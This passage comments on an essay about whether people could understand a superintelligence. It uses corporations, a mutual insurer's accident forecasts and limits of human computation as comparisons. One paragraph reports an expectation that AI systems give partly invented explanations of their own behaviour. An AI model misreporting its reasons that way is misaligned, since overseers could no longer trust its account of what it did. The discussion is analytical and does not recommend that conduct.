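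According to a footnote, the argument that people couldn't understand a superintelligence may be circular, since it partly relies on defining superintelligence as beyond human comprehension.

One commenter replied that superintelligences already exist by this standard, because governments and corporations put a lot of thought into organising and motivating their people. The essay's author largely agreed about corporations. In the essay, a person together with a corporation as complex as Microsoft may meet all three conditions, but a person together with a lemonade stand does not. A person together with the economy also fails, because the economy doesn't identify with people. But even a large corporation and its employee don't form a unified being, because the employee can reasonably want things the corporation doesn't, such as more free time.

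If Microsoft qualifies, the second condition can't mean that people fail to understand the whole's goals and reasons. Employees, journalists and investors explain much of what Microsoft does by its wish to sell software and computing services. Its main aims are quite easy to understand, even though nobody has the capacity to follow all its contracts and code at once.

### Whether being out-predicted means being unable to understand

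A mutual insurance company belongs to its policyholders, so they are parts of it, much as shareholders are parts of a firm. Suppose a young driver thinks he has a 1 per cent chance of an accident this year, while the insurer puts it at 9 per cent. If 9 per cent of similar drivers do have accidents, the insurer predicts him better than he predicts himself. He may still understand that it sets premiums to cover its expected claims, and that this is why his own premium is so high. A part can also fail to understand a whole that makes no predictions about it, as a liver cell doesn't understand the person it belongs to, even though the person makes no forecasts about that cell.

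The driver could match the insurer's forecast by reading its accident tables, so he lacked only information. The essay's test requires an advantage that the lower level can't match. A fair trial would therefore have to give people the same data as the AI and suitable tools, but it is hard to say which tools should count. If people may use the AI itself, they can always match its forecasts, but if they may not use any computer, an ordinary spreadsheet might pass the test. The result depends on which tools the experimenters count as the person's and which as part of the higher level.

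Another commenter pointed out that prediction may need only approximation and a lot of data, not intelligence. A system could then predict people very well without having any goals or reasons for those people to understand.

The essay compares people to sensory systems, which no amount of memory or computing power would help. This comparison is also doubtful, because a person with enough time and paper can carry out any computation that a digital computer can, whereas nothing suggests that an enlarged sensory system could take on arbitrary tasks.

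Time would still be an obstacle. At one step a second, a person would need about 32 million years to work through what a machine performing 10¹⁵ steps a second does in a single second. Following every step also wouldn't amount to understanding, as Searle's memorised rulebook shows. People would need a summary of the superintelligence's aims and reasons. The theorems don't rule out such a summary, but they don't guarantee that there is one people could grasp.

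The superintelligence might provide the summary itself. But Fields and colleagues expect AI systems to give partly invented explanations of their own behaviour, much as people do, so users would have to check its account against what it did. Users might also interpret the superintelligence too much in human terms. The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever has suggested that people model others with the same circuits they use to model themselves, which the essay's author quotes with approval in *soycarts s shortform*. If so, people should find a government easier to understand than a superintelligence whose motives were unlike their own.

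The commenter who compared superintelligences to corporations gave a reason for some optimism. No physical system can attend to everything at once, so a superintelligence would probably have to delegate work to smaller agents, each with only a fraction of its computing power. It would have to put its plans into messages that these agents could use, and people might be able to read some of them. But a message could contain only an order, which can be much shorter than the reasons for it.
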